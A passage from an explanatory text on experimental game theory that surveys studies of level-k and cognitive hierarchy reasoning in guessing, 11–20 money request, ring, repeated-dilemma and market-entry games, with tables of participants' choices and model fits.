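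Many readers explained their choices, and their comments show that a number can be a misleading guide to the reasoning behind it. Nagel and colleagues took a random sample of 50 comments from *Spektrum* readers who had followed the reasoning to 0. Of these readers, 21 chose a number between 0 and 1. The other 29 realised that not everyone would get that far and chose a higher number, mostly below 10. The average choice of all 50 was 6, which is close to the level-5 guess of 6.6, but these readers had reasoned past five steps to the equilibrium and then underestimated how far from it the others would be. Nobody in the comments stopped at exactly four steps.

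Twenty-one *Spektrum* entrants reported first running a contest of their own, among friends or in a school class. Half of them submitted a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all entrants. One man played the game with 150 people in an internet newsgroup, where the winning number was 14.81, and then submitted 14.2, which came very close to winning. His number alone would put him at level 3, where the predicted guess is 14.8, but he chose it using data from the newsgroup game.

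To compare groups, Nagel and colleagues treated each set of guesses as a mixture of four bell curves and a uniform spread over the whole range. They fixed one curve near the equilibrium and let the data determine the centres of the other three. For newspaper readers, the centres came out at 33.5, 22.9 and 13.5, close to the predictions of 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. The centres were similar in the other groups, but the share of people at each one varied a lot:

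| Group | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Near equilibrium | Uniform spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 86 students in the laboratory | 38% | 18% | 10% | 0% | 34% |
| 7,889 newspaper readers | 11% | 23% | 12% | 27% | 27% |
| 146 economists and game-theory students | 17% | 10% | 8% | 55% | 11% |

People trained in game theory clearly choose the equilibrium more often. That doesn't necessarily mean they reason better about others, because most of them were playing against other trained people, and a low guess is sensible when you expect low guesses. This reason doesn't justify the choice of 0 by some newspaper readers, whose opponents were mostly untrained.

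Nagel and colleagues also think that time to reflect makes equilibrium choices more common, because some students who took the game home for a week chose the equilibrium, and nobody in Nagel's first groups did. Their own estimates make this doubtful. Among second-year economics students in Barcelona, the estimated share near the equilibrium was 14% for those who answered in class and 7% for those who took the game home.

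### Sixteen games that separate the rules

To avoid relying on one guess per person, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, had 88 students in San Diego play 16 games in which the competing rules give different answers. The students had a new partner for each game and got no feedback until the end.

Each player in these games has a lower limit of 100 or 300, an upper limit of 500 or 900, and a target of 0.5, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.5. Each player tries to guess as close as possible to their own target times their partner's guess. A perfect guess earns 300 points. Each unit of error lowers the score by 1.1 points up to an error of 200, and by 0.1 points after that. The two players usually have different limits and targets, which change from game to game.

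Suppose your limits are 300 and 900 and your target is 0.7, while your partner's limits are 100 and 900 and their target is 1.3. At level 1 you expect your partner's guess to average 500, so you guess 0.7 × 500 = 350. At level 2 you assume your partner is at level 1. Such a partner expects your guess to average 600 and guesses 1.3 × 600 = 780, so you guess 0.7 × 780 = 546. A level-2 partner would expect you to guess 350 and would guess 1.3 × 350 = 455, so at level 3 you guess 0.7 × 455 = 318.5.

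Another rule is to eliminate your partner's dominated guesses and treat the rest as equally likely. Any guess below 1.3 × 300 = 390 is dominated for your partner. The remaining guesses, from 390 to 900, average 645, so you guess 451.5. In equilibrium you guess 300. When the product of the two targets is below 1, as it is here (0.91), each round of best responses lowers the guesses until one player reaches a lower limit. When the product is above 1, the guesses rise until one player reaches an upper limit.

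Here is how the rules compare in three of the games. In all of them your target is 0.7 and your partner's limits are 100 and 900:

| Your limits | Partner's target | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | One round of elimination | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100–500 | 0.5 | 350 | 105 | 122.5 | 122.5 | 100 |
| 300–900 | 1.3 | 350 | 546 | 318.5 | 451.5 | 300 |
| 300–500 | 1.5 | 350 | 420 | 367.5 | 420 | 500 |

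A level-1 player guesses 350 every time, because nothing that affects this player's guess changes between the games. The other rules' guesses vary, each in a different pattern. Elimination gives the same guess as level 3 in the first game and level 2 in the third, so an observer who saw only one of those games could confuse the rules, but no other rule in the table produces all three of its guesses. Across all 16 games, any two of the rules that Costa-Gomes and Crawford considered give different guesses in at least eight. Level 2 and one round of elimination, which always give the same guess in Nagel's game, differ in 13.

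About half of the students matched a single rule surprisingly often. Of the 88, 43 guessed within 0.5 of the number their rule prescribes in at least seven of the 16 games, and three of them did so in all 16. Chance can't plausibly explain this, because each game allowed between 200 and 800 different whole-number guesses. Of the 43, 20 matched level 1, 12 matched level 2, three matched level 3 and eight matched equilibrium. None matched an elimination rule.

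The people at levels 1 to 3 had evidently understood the games and calculated correctly. Confusion, spite or fear of risk can't explain their departures from equilibrium, because any of those would have prevented the exact matches. The remaining explanation is that they had wrong beliefs about their partners.

The eight equilibrium players are harder to interpret. They often deviated from equilibrium in games where one target was above 1 and the other below, even though the usual ways of finding an equilibrium work just as well there. In games where the level-3 guess differs from the equilibrium, all 44 of their deviations were in the direction of the level-3 guess. Some of them were probably using a rule of thumb that often gives the equilibrium guess.

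The other 45 students fitted the rules less closely, and some rule would fit each of them best even if they followed none. Costa-Gomes and Crawford therefore also treated each student's 16 guesses as a rule, and checked whether it explained other students' guesses better than the original rules did. If they had overlooked a common way of thinking, the students who used it should have made similar guesses. They found only five small clusters, with 11 students in all. The test also undermined many of the weaker classifications. After taking account of it and the search data described below, they could classify 55 students: 29 at level 1, 14 at level 2, one at level 3, ten at equilibrium and one who responded to how people really played. For the remaining 33, they doubted that anyone could do much better than a model of random guessing.

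### What people looked up

For 71 of the students, the limits and targets were hidden behind boxes on the screen. These students could open the boxes as often as they liked, but only one at a time, and they weren't allowed to take notes. The computer recorded every click.

Each rule requires different information. A level-1 player needs the partner's two limits and their own target, but not the partner's target. A level-2 player has to work out what a level-1 partner would guess, which takes the player's own limits and the partner's target. Someone looking for the equilibrium has to check whether the product of the two targets is above or below 1. Costa-Gomes and Crawford also assumed that people look up numbers one right after another when they are about to combine them. They could then score each student's clicks by how densely they contained the sequence that a rule requires.

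Adding the search data left most classifications unchanged. Two students moved from level 2 to level 1, two unclear cases became clear, and four classifications became doubtful. Most of the few students whose guesses had weakly suggested elimination had searched as if following another rule.

The guesses weighed nearly six times as much as the searches in the combined estimate, so this is not fully independent confirmation. Searches alone were less reliable. One of the two students who matched level 2 in all 16 games had clicks that best fitted level 3. Another student made nine exact level-1 guesses but habitually looked at their own target after looking at one of the partner's limits and before looking at the other, so the procedure classed them as someone who eliminates dominated guesses. Costa-Gomes and Crawford think this student was a level-1 player who clicked in an unexpected order.

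In separate sessions, another 148 people played against a computer after learning which rule it followed and how to work out its guesses. Most of them could then find the right response, including the equilibrium one, so people like the students were capable of the calculation. Elimination seems to come less naturally. Crawford and colleagues report that 19 people were trained to respond to a single round of elimination and passed a test on it, but seven of them drifted into playing level 2.

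The students in the experiment came from quantitative courses, and about a fifth of those in the main sessions dropped out or failed a test of the rules before play began, so the rest were probably better than average at this kind of task. The games also can't distinguish level-k from the cognitive hierarchy. With these payoffs, the best response to a mixture of partners is the best response to the middle one, so at τ = 1.5, hierarchy players at levels 2 and 3 both make the guess that the level-k model predicts for level 2.

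### The 11–20 game

In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) looked for a game simple enough for a single choice to reveal how many steps a player reasons. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives the amount they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

The natural starting point is 20, the most that anyone can get for certain. A level-1 player expects the other player to request 20, so the best request is 19, which pays 39. A level-2 player expects 19 and does best by requesting 18, which pays 38, and a level-3 player expects 18 and does best by requesting 17, which pays 37.

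Arad and Rubinstein designed the game to avoid several difficulties of the guessing game. The choice of anchor hardly matters, because 19 is also the best response to someone who picks at random. It pays 19 plus a one-in-ten chance of the bonus, or 21 on average, while 20 and 18 pay 20. A level-2 player also doesn't need to be certain that others will request 19, because 18 is still the best request as long as they think more than 52.5% of people will do so. In the guessing game, any change in beliefs changes the best guess. The money-request game also has no dominated choices to eliminate. Winning the bonus takes nothing from the other player, so players have no reason to hold back out of kindness.

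The game also has no equilibrium in which both players make a definite choice, so players can't settle on one instead of counting steps. In the only symmetric equilibrium, they randomise over requests from 15 to 20. They are willing to do this only if each of these requests pays the same on average, and since 20 always pays 20, the others must too. A request of 19 pays 20 on average if the other player requests 20 with probability 5%, and a request of 18 does so if the other player requests 19 with probability 10%. The same calculation gives 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15.

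The players were economics students in Tel Aviv who hadn't studied game theory. The table shows the equilibrium and the choices of 108 students in the original game, along with the results of two variants:

| Request | Level | Equilibrium of the original game | Original game | Extra bonus for 20 | Flat cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 47% | 40% |
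| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| 11–14 | 6–9 | 0% | 13% | 3% | 8% |

In the original game, 74% of students requested 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45% in equilibrium. Only 7% requested 15 or 16, compared with 50% in equilibrium. After everyone had chosen, Arad and Rubinstein asked the students, without prior warning, to explain their choices in writing. Almost everyone who requested 18 or 19 described counting down from 20, as did 77% of those who requested 17. Students who requested less than 17 often said they were guessing, and only one described four steps of reasoning.

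Few people went below 17 even in the flat-cost variant, where doing so did not reduce their guaranteed payment. In this variant, which 53 students played, every number below 20 guarantees 17 shekels, whereas in the original game each further step gives up a certain shekel. In the other variant, played by 72 students, a player who requests 20 also wins the bonus if the other requests 11. This leaves the equilibrium and the choices at levels 1 to 3 unchanged, but it makes 20 more attractive. The share of students at levels 1 to 3 was 79%, almost the same as in the original game, but most of them were now at level 1. Students who expected more people to request 20 had good reason to request 19. The number of steps in someone's choice thus partly reflects what they expect of others in that particular game, so it would be risky to treat it as a fixed trait.

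The 11–20 game makes it easier to infer a player's level of reasoning from their choice, but the inference is still uncertain. Given what the students in the original game did, 17 was the most profitable request, paying 23 shekels on average, compared with 22.4 for 16 and 20.4 for 18. As in Nagel's sessions, a player who simply had a good sense of what others would do would have made a popular choice, and here would have counted as a level-3 thinker. In the cognitive hierarchy model with the best-fitting τ, 2.36, everyone from level 3 up requests 17, so that request doesn't show whether a player reasoned three steps or ten. The statistical model that Arad and Rubinstein prefer includes only levels 0 to 3 and has to attribute 32% of choices to random error.

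Later experiments reproduced the basic result but raised doubts about the explanation. In *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, Lindner and Sutter found the same shallow reasoning, which changed little when people played repeatedly. But under time pressure, choices came closer to equilibrium. People in a hurry seem unlikely to reason more deeply, and Lindner and Sutter suggest that the result may be a coincidence, because having less time to think may make the high numbers less attractive.

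Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2018) also replicated the original pattern in *Noisy Introspection in the 11–20 Game*. They fitted four models of strategic thinking to these results and tested the models on five other games with a very similar structure. In the models that predicted best, players make mistakes and all expect each other to do so, which most level-k models leave out.

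## Experiments on what sets a person's depth of reasoning

A player's level may reflect a limit on their ability to reason or, as Crawford and colleagues suspect, what they expect other people to do. Or the game itself may set the level. The 11–20 game, for example, may prompt people to count down from 20, while the same people might follow a quite different rule in another game.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If ability sets the level, a person should show about the same level in games of similar difficulty, and people with higher levels should do better on reasoning tests. If beliefs set it, the level should change when the opponent changes. And if the game itself prompts the reasoning, a person's level in one game will be a poor predictor of their choices in another.

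### The same people in different games

Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, had 116 students at Ohio State University play ten games without feedback. Six were two-person guessing games from Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment, and four were new "undercutting games". In one undercutting game, two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by picking 4 when the other picks a number above 4, or by picking one less than the other's number when it is 4 or lower. The best response to a random choice is 4, so level 1 picks 4, level 2 picks 3, level 3 picks 2, and higher levels pick 1, the equilibrium choice.

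If a level were a fixed trait, a student would have the same level in every game. The table below compares how often students' levels matched across games with how often they would match by chance. It also shows a weaker test, which allows some games to be harder than others but expects students to keep the same order. For example, if Anne's level is higher than Bob's in one game, it should also be higher in another. The last column gives the ratio of pairs of students whose order reversed to pairs whose order stayed the same. It would be close to 0 if rankings were stable and 1 if they were random.

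| Games compared | Same level in both | Expected by chance | Reversals per stable pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% | 0.29 |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% | 0.89 |
| All undercutting games against all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% | 1.10 |

Levels were fairly stable within the undercutting games, where 39% of students had the same level in all four. In the guessing games, only 6% had the same level in all six, and knowing a student's level in one game hardly helped to predict it in another. Knowing a student's level in one family of games didn't help at all to predict it in the other family. Stahl and Wilson had earlier classed 35 of 48 people as stable across two sets of games, but Georganas and colleagues point out that the standard was lenient, because someone counted as stable if their later choices made it at least 15% likely that they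 were still the same type.

Some of the instability may come from errors in measuring levels. Only 14% of the guesses exactly matched the prediction of some level or the equilibrium, compared with 49% in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data, so a statistical procedure had to find the closest level for the rest. That procedure tends to label random guesses as level 1 because it allows bigger misses at that level than at higher ones. It does so because a level-1 player has little idea what the other player will guess and so loses little, on average, by missing the best guess.

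In the guessing games, many students may not have had a level to measure. When Georganas and colleagues changed the payoffs of one guessing game to give it dominant strategies, the guesses barely changed. Very few students picked a dominant strategy, although anyone who best-responds to any belief should have. Georganas and colleagues conclude that people have several rules of thumb and that the game and its presentation trigger one or another. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's participants may have started thinking in levels because they had to read 19 screens of instructions and calculate best guesses for both players before they could take part. The Ohio State students read five pages of instructions and took no such test.

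Georganas and colleagues also gave the students five short quizzes. Scores for IQ and memory didn't differ significantly between levels in either family of games. In the undercutting games, students at levels 0 and 1 did worse on a test of reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Another quiz, the Cognitive Reflection Test, has three questions whose obvious answer is wrong. In the guessing games, level-2 students scored higher on it than level-3 students and those who played the equilibrium. Level 2 was also the most profitable level, because most students were at level 1. This pattern is hard to explain if a level measures ability, but easy to explain if good reasoners have a realistic idea of what others do.

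### Raising the stakes and changing the opponent

Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, offer a theory that includes both ability and beliefs. Each further step of reasoning has a cost, $c(k)$, which depends on the person, and a value, $v(k)$, which depends on the payoffs of the game. The person stops at the first step that is worth its cost when the next one isn't:

$$\hat{k} = \min\{k : c(k) \le v(k) \text{ and } c(k+1) > v(k+1)\}.$$

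Alaoui and Penta assume only that people behave as if they did this calculation. Their theory implies that a person's depth of reasoning isn't fixed, because higher stakes raise $v$ and can make further steps worthwhile.

$\hat{k}$ is the limit of what the player understands, but the player may choose at a lower level. Suppose you can manage five steps and you think your opponent can manage three. If you expect the opponent to use all three, you play at level 4. If you think the opponent believes you can manage only one step, you expect them to play at level 2, so you play at level 3. Against an opponent who can reason further than you, you can't work out what they will do, so you play at your own limit of five. The observed level may therefore understate a person's ability unless they face someone they consider at least as capable.

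To test this, Alaoui and Penta had 120 students in Barcelona play a version of the 11–20 game in which players who tie get 10 extra tokens. This makes 11 the best response to 11, so the chain of best responses stops there instead of returning to 20. In some sessions, the students knew whether their opponent studied humanities or a subject such as mathematics or science. In others, they knew whether the opponent had scored high or low on a test. Some rounds had a larger bonus for undercutting.

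One treatment changed only the opponent's belief about whom they were playing. A science student still played against a number picked by a humanities student, but that student had picked it when facing another humanities student instead of a science student.

Students chose as if they reasoned further when the bonus was larger and when they thought their opponents were more sophisticated. The opponent's identity mattered more when the bonus was small. Results from the treatment that changed the opponent's beliefs also fit the theory.

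However, a larger bonus could lead a player who is unsure what the other will do to request less, even without deeper reasoning. Ignoring ties, requesting 17 instead of 20 means giving up 3 tokens, which is worth doing for a 20-token bonus if the chance of winning it is above 15%. For an 80-token bonus, a 4% chance is enough.

The effect of changing opponents also has more than one interpretation. People may hold back when they expect little of the other player, which would mean that beliefs set their level. But they may also try harder against a clever opponent, as Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016) point out in *Bounded Reasoning*. They would then get further, but the difficulty of the reasoning would still determine where they stop. Not everyone responds to the opponent. In the undercutting games, Georganas and colleagues found significantly higher levels against the student with the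 best quiz score than against the one with the worst, but found no such difference in the guessing games. The students who played the equilibrium were the least likely to adjust, and mostly played it even against the lowest scorer.

Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about others' reasoning*, developed a "tutorial method" to separate the level a person can reach from the level they play. The method teaches people the game while keeping their opponents the same. If people change their choices once they understand the game, their ability had limited their reasoning. Otherwise, they had probably stopped because of what they expected from others. In the 2020 version, they conclude that neither ability nor beliefs alone explain shallow play in general, and that many people take account of how much reason their opponent has to think hard.

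### Ring games

All of these experiments measure levels by counting steps from an assumed anchor. Terri Kneeland avoided assuming an anchor in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (2015) by using *ring games*, which test how many layers of belief in other people's rationality a player's choices reflect.

Friedenberg and colleagues explain the idea with two games for two players. Player 2's payoffs are the same in both:

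| Player 2's choice | Player 1 plays a | Player 1 plays b | Player 1 plays c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **a** | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| **b** | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| **c** | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Only player 1's payoffs differ between the two games. In one game, a is player 1's best action whatever player 2 does, and in the other it is c. A player 2 who is certain that player 1 is rational chooses a in one game, earning 20, and b in the other, earning 18. A player 2 who ignores player 1's payoffs has no reason to expect different behaviour in the two games, and so makes the same choice in both. This holds whether that player expects a random choice, a favourite letter or anything else, so the researcher doesn't have to specify an anchor.

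In a ring of four players, each player's payoff depends on their own choice and that of the next player round the ring, and only player 4 has a dominant action. If player 4's payoffs change, player 1 has a reason to respond only if player 1 believes that player 2 believes that player 3 believes that player 4 is rational. Comparing people's choices in different positions therefore shows how many layers of belief about others' rationality they use.

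Friedenberg and colleagues noticed a third kind of behaviour, in which a player reasons about how the other player decides without being certain that the other is rational. Suppose player 2 thinks player 1 is 80% likely to be rational and 20% likely to follow an odd rule, such as picking any action that could pay the lucky number 6. With the payoffs in their example, this rule leads player 1 to choose c in the first game and b in the second. Player 2 then does best by choosing a in the first game, for an expected 17.6, and c in the second, for 16. These choices differ between the games, which shows that player 2 is thinking about how player 1 decides, but someone certain that player 1 is rational would choose differently.

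This gives each person two limits. The *rationality bound* counts how many layers of belief in rationality a person's choices fit: I am rational, I believe you are rational, I believe that you believe I am, and so on. The *cognitive bound* counts the same layers but requires only that each player has some method for choosing, good or bad. If someone's cognitive bound is higher than their rationality bound, they can reason further about others than their belief in other people's rationality goes, so ability can't be what limits their rationality bound.

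Applying this to Kneeland's data, Friedenberg and colleagues found a cognitive bound of 1 for 12% of people, 2 for 22%, 3 for 28% and at least 4 for 38%. The cognitive bound was higher than the rationality bound for 47% of the people whose rationality bound was 1 or 2. This gap was most common among the deepest reasoners. More than half of those with a cognitive bound of at least 4 had a lower rationality bound, compared with about a fifth of those with a cognitive bound of 2. A simulation in which each person's two bounds were equal but people made random mistakes did not reproduce this pattern.

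A later experiment found an even larger gap. In *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) estimate that ability doesn't explain the limited belief in rationality of at least 60% of participants. The estimate is cautious because it assumes that people have as much belief in rationality, and do as little other reasoning about how people choose, as their choices allow. Participants with a gap also earned more on average than those without one, which suggests that doubting other people's rationality was often sensible. The choices of 88% of participants fit a model in which others either are rational or follow one of three rules: aim for the highest possible payoff, make the worst outcome as good as possible, or pick the action whose payoffs have the largest sum.

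Partial confidence in others could also explain why levels shift between games. In another example from Friedenberg and colleagues, Ann chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right. Right is always better for Bob. If he chooses right, Ann gets 10 for down and nothing for up. If he chooses left, she gets 10 for up and an amount *x* for down. Suppose Ann is 80% sure that Bob will choose right. She then expects 2 from up and 8 + 0.2*x* from down. When *x* is 0, she chooses down, as if she were certain that Bob is rational. When *x* is −50, she expects −2 from down, so she chooses up, as if she had no faith in his rationality. Her ability and her opinion of Bob are the same in both games, but an observer who inferred her level from her choices would conclude that it had dropped.

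### Opponents who may think further

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy players always believe that they reason further than everyone else. Halevy and colleagues looked for people whose beliefs don't fit this assumption by asking how much they would pay to play two different games. In the simpler game, the opponent has a dominant action, and the best response to it pays exactly $12. The harder game has these payoffs, with the participant's first:

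| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **a** | 0, 12 | 12, 14 | 13, 12 | 11, 8 |
| **b** | 4, 0 | 14, 0 | 0, 16 | 6, 4 |
| **c** | 10, 16 | 0, 5 | 11, 0 | 12, 0 |
| **d** | 13, 7 | 8, 11 | 6, 10 | 0, 12 |

An opponent who looks only at their own payoffs picks C, which has the highest average payoff. An opponent who reasons further expects the participant to choose a or b, and so picks B or C. A participant who reasons in levels therefore expects B or C. Choosing a against C pays 13, and choosing b against B pays 14. Even if the participant is unsure which to expect, the better of a and b is worth more than 12. So this participant should value the harder game more than the simpler one.

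A player may believe the opponent is rational but be unable to tell what a rational opponent would do. That player has no reason to rule out A and D, because each of the opponent's four actions is a best response to some belief. If all four seem equally likely, choosing action a has an expected payoff of only 9, and the simpler game looks better.

Halevy and colleagues had 235 students in Toronto choose their actions in each game and then choose between the outcome of the game and each of a list of sure amounts of money. They focused on the 343 cases in which a participant had chosen the best response in the simpler game. In 55% of these, the participant valued the simpler game at least as much as the harder one, which contradicts the level-based models. The share was 63% among participants who valued the simpler game at about $12, and so were confident that the opponent was rational. The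 share stayed near half when Halevy and colleagues excluded participants who might just prefer small games or games with a definite equilibrium.

These results show that many people are less sure of what a rational opponent will do than the models allow, but they don't show that people think the opponent reasons more deeply than they do. Each participant faced both an undergraduate and a PhD student in economics. If this uncertainty came from expecting a cleverer opponent, it should mostly arise with the PhD student. Most people gave the same answer for both, and only 12.5% of participants fitted the models against the undergraduate but not the PhD student, while 16% did the reverse.

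According to Halevy and colleagues, a brain imaging study by Coricelli and Nagel (2009) found that people who don't reason deeply about others show brain activity similar to that of people taking risks with no opponent. This fits the idea that a level-1 player treats the other person's choice as a matter of chance, but it doesn't show whether such a player could have reasoned further.

### What people write to a teammate

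Researchers can also ask people to explain their reasoning, as long as people have a reason to answer honestly. Burchardi and Penczynski (2014) put people into teams of two. Each member suggests a choice and writes one message to persuade the other. Both then submit a final decision, and a computer picks one of the two decisions. People write their message before they see their teammate's, so it reflects their own reasoning, and a clear explanation makes the teammate more likely to follow their advice.

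Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, repeated the original experiment with 72 people in Virginia. Assistants read the messages and recorded the lowest level that fitted each one, along with any guess it contained about how an unthinking player would behave. In the two-thirds guessing game, these guesses averaged 57.6, close to the 55.3 in the original study and, like it, significantly above the usual anchor of 50. The messages also revealed level-0 players, who didn't think about others at all. They made up 11 of the 72 people in the new experiment and about a fifth in the original, although estimates based on choices usually find few or none.

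Wang and colleagues then applied the method to a puzzle from one of Goeree and colleagues' variants of the 11–20 game. In this variant, a row of boxes runs from 19 down to 11, with 20 at the right-hand end. A player wins the bonus by choosing the box immediately to the left of the other player's. Starting from 20, level 1 chooses 11, level 2 chooses 12, and only level 9 reaches 19. Yet most people choose 19 or 20, and it is hard to believe that so many of them reason nine steps.

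The messages suggest a simpler explanation. Of the 31 people who showed no reasoning about others, only 12 proposed 20, while eight proposed 19 and the rest were spread out. The best response to that mixture is 19, so 19 is a level-1 choice, and the best response to 19 is 20, so 20 is a level-2 choice. But people who did reason about others expected unthinking players to choose 20 about 70% of the time, so their beliefs were inaccurate too. Many people also said they just wanted a safe payoff.

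The method gives some support to the idea that a person has a typical depth of reasoning. People's choices in the guessing game and the rearranged 11–20 game were uncorrelated (−0.02), but the levels in their messages had a correlation of 0.26 or 0.27, depending on how generously the assistants read them. Some of the instability that Georganas and colleagues found may therefore come from inferring levels from choices, but the message correlations are weak and neither is significant at the usual 5% level.

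The game still made a big difference. The lowest level that fitted the message was 0 for 34 people in the rearranged game, compared with 16 in the ordinary 11–20 game. Seven messages showed at least two steps in the rearranged game, compared with 28 in the ordinary one. The ordinary version always came last, so practice may explain part of the change, but the same people clearly don't reason a fixed number of steps in every game.

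### Levels in whole strategies

In a single prisoner's dilemma, everyone from level 1 up defects, so we can't tell how deeply people reason from their choices. In *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) avoid this problem by applying levels to whole plans for playing a repeated dilemma. They had 394 students play 25 matches, each against a random opponent. After every round, the match had a 75% chance of continuing. Players got 25 points each if both defected and 32, 40 or 48 each if both cooperated, depending on the group. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12.

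Before each match, students picked one of ten strategies, such as always defecting, always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. The "grim" strategy cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the match. A match lasts four rounds on average. Against a grim opponent, always defecting earns 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 points on average, while playing grim earns four times the reward for mutual cooperation, which is 128 points if the reward is 32 and 192 if it is 48. Against an opponent who always defects, playing grim earns 13 points less than always defecting, because of the first round. If these were the only two possible opponents, a student should expect to gain from playing grim only if they thought the chance of meeting a grim opponent was above 81% with a reward of 32, or above 16% with a reward of 48.

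Gill and Rosokha assume that level-0 players pick one of the ten strategies at random, and derive levels 1 and 2 from there in the usual way. The same strategy can fit both levels, so they also paid students to report how likely they thought each strategy was, in the first match and again in the last.

They counted a student as fitting a level if both the strategy and the reported beliefs came close enough to it, allowing errors that cost about 11% or 12% of the possible payoff. They chose this tolerance to maximise the share of students who fitted exactly one level:

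| | Level 1 only | Level 2 only | Both | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First match | 15% | 20% | 35% | 31% |
| Last match | 8% | 33% | 26% | 34% |

Students with higher cognitive ability were more likely to be at level 2. Among those who fitted only one level, students who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of completing visual patterns were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. Gill and Rosokha note that several studies of single-round reasoning also link ability to higher levels, in contrast to the mostly negative results of Georganas and colleagues. But the link doesn't show whether ability or belief is the direct cause. A more able student might be at level 2 because they can reason further, or because they have a better idea of what others will do.

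Experience had a larger effect. Students who fitted only one level were 22 percentage points more likely to be at level 2 in the last match than in the first. But by then they had seen how 24 opponents played, so they could have learned to expect level-1 strategies without working them out.

Higher levels did not always mean less cooperation. Gill and Rosokha assigned students who fitted both levels to the closer one. With this classification, 84% of level-2 students chose to always defect in the first match when the reward for mutual cooperation was 32. When the reward was 48, none chose a strategy that starts by defecting.

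## Experiments with coordination and hiding games

In the guessing and money-request games, a player does best by thinking one step further than the others. In coordination games, all players gain when their choices fit together, and whether thinking further helps with that depends on the game.

### Entering a market

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran pilot experiments with market-entry games, in which players decide at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. The players couldn't communicate, and nothing indicated who should enter. Yet the number of entrants came close to the market's capacity. "To a psychologist, it looks like magic," Kahneman wrote in 1988, as quoted by Camerer and colleagues. According to Crawford and colleagues, the number of entrants was even closer to capacity than it would be in equilibrium.

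Crawford and colleagues use a two-player version to show how a mixture of levels can produce this result. Suppose the market has room for one, and the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Other enters | Other stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Enter** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Stay out** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The players are in identical positions, so the natural equilibrium for comparison is the one in which both enter with the same probability *p*. Each player then earns 3(1 − *p*) on average by entering and *p* by staying out. Players are willing to randomise only if these are equal, so *p* is 75%. Exactly one player enters 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time.

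If players reason in levels from a uniform anchor, a level-1 player expects the other to be equally likely to enter or stay out. Entering is then worth 1.5 and staying out 0.5, so the level-1 player enters. Level 2 therefore stays out, level 3 enters and level 4 stays out. Two players coordinate when one is at an odd level and the other is at an even level. If half the population is at odd levels, this happens 50% of the time. The coordination rate is higher than in equilibrium as long as the share at odd levels is between 25% and 75%.

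Players in this model don't try to coordinate. A level-2 player stays out because they expect the other player to be level 1 and to enter. Two level-2 players would both stay out, and if everyone were at the same level, no pair would coordinate. *Coordination and Sophistication* likewise predicts that in some games without focal points, players coordinate more often when they think they differ in cognitive ability. It also predicts that being more sophisticated can be a disadvantage, as in the table above, where a level-2 player who meets a level-1 player gets 1 and the level-1 player gets 3.

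In the model, each level makes the same choice even if the larger prize rises from 3 to 9, a change that lowers the equilibrium rate of coordination to 18%. Crawford and colleagues consider this a weakness of the model because people often respond to such changes.

If people entered a market one at a time, each could count the earlier entrants and stay out once the market was full. The cognitive hierarchy works in a similar way with many players. Camerer and colleagues point out that higher-level players act as if they were moving later, because they work out what the lower levels will do and fill the gaps.

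The cognitive hierarchy model also predicts that people will enter small markets too often and large ones too rarely, and both patterns appeared in experiments. In an entry game with 12 players, the best-fitting τ was 0.73, which puts 48% of players at level 0. Half of these enter whatever the size of the market, and the other half stay out. So at least 24% of all players should enter even when there is room for only two of the 12, and at least 24% should stay out even when there is room for ten. But this τ is about half the usual 1.5, so much of the model's fit comes from assuming that nearly half the players don't think about the others at all.

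### Stag hunts and bank runs

A mixture of levels helps when players need to do different things, but in the stag hunt they need to do the same thing. Suppose a player who hunts stag gets 4 if the other player does too and nothing otherwise, while a player who hunts hare always gets 3. There is an equilibrium in which both hunt stag and another in which both hunt hare, and both players prefer the first.

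Stag is worth choosing only if the other player is more than 75% likely to choose it. A uniform anchor makes this probability 50%, so a level-1 player expects 2 from stag and chooses hare. A level-2 player expects the other to choose hare and does the same, as do players at all higher levels. If the anchor chose stag 80% of the time instead, stag would be worth 3.2 to a level-1 player, and everyone from level 1 up would choose it. The anchor therefore determines what these players choose, and reasoning more than one step ahead doesn't help them do better.

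Camerer and colleagues say that in a wide range of experiments with two-player games of this kind, people tend to choose the action that does best against an opponent who flips a coin, even when another equilibrium pays everyone more. This agrees with the uniform anchor. The lower-paying outcome is also more common in larger groups, as their model predicts.

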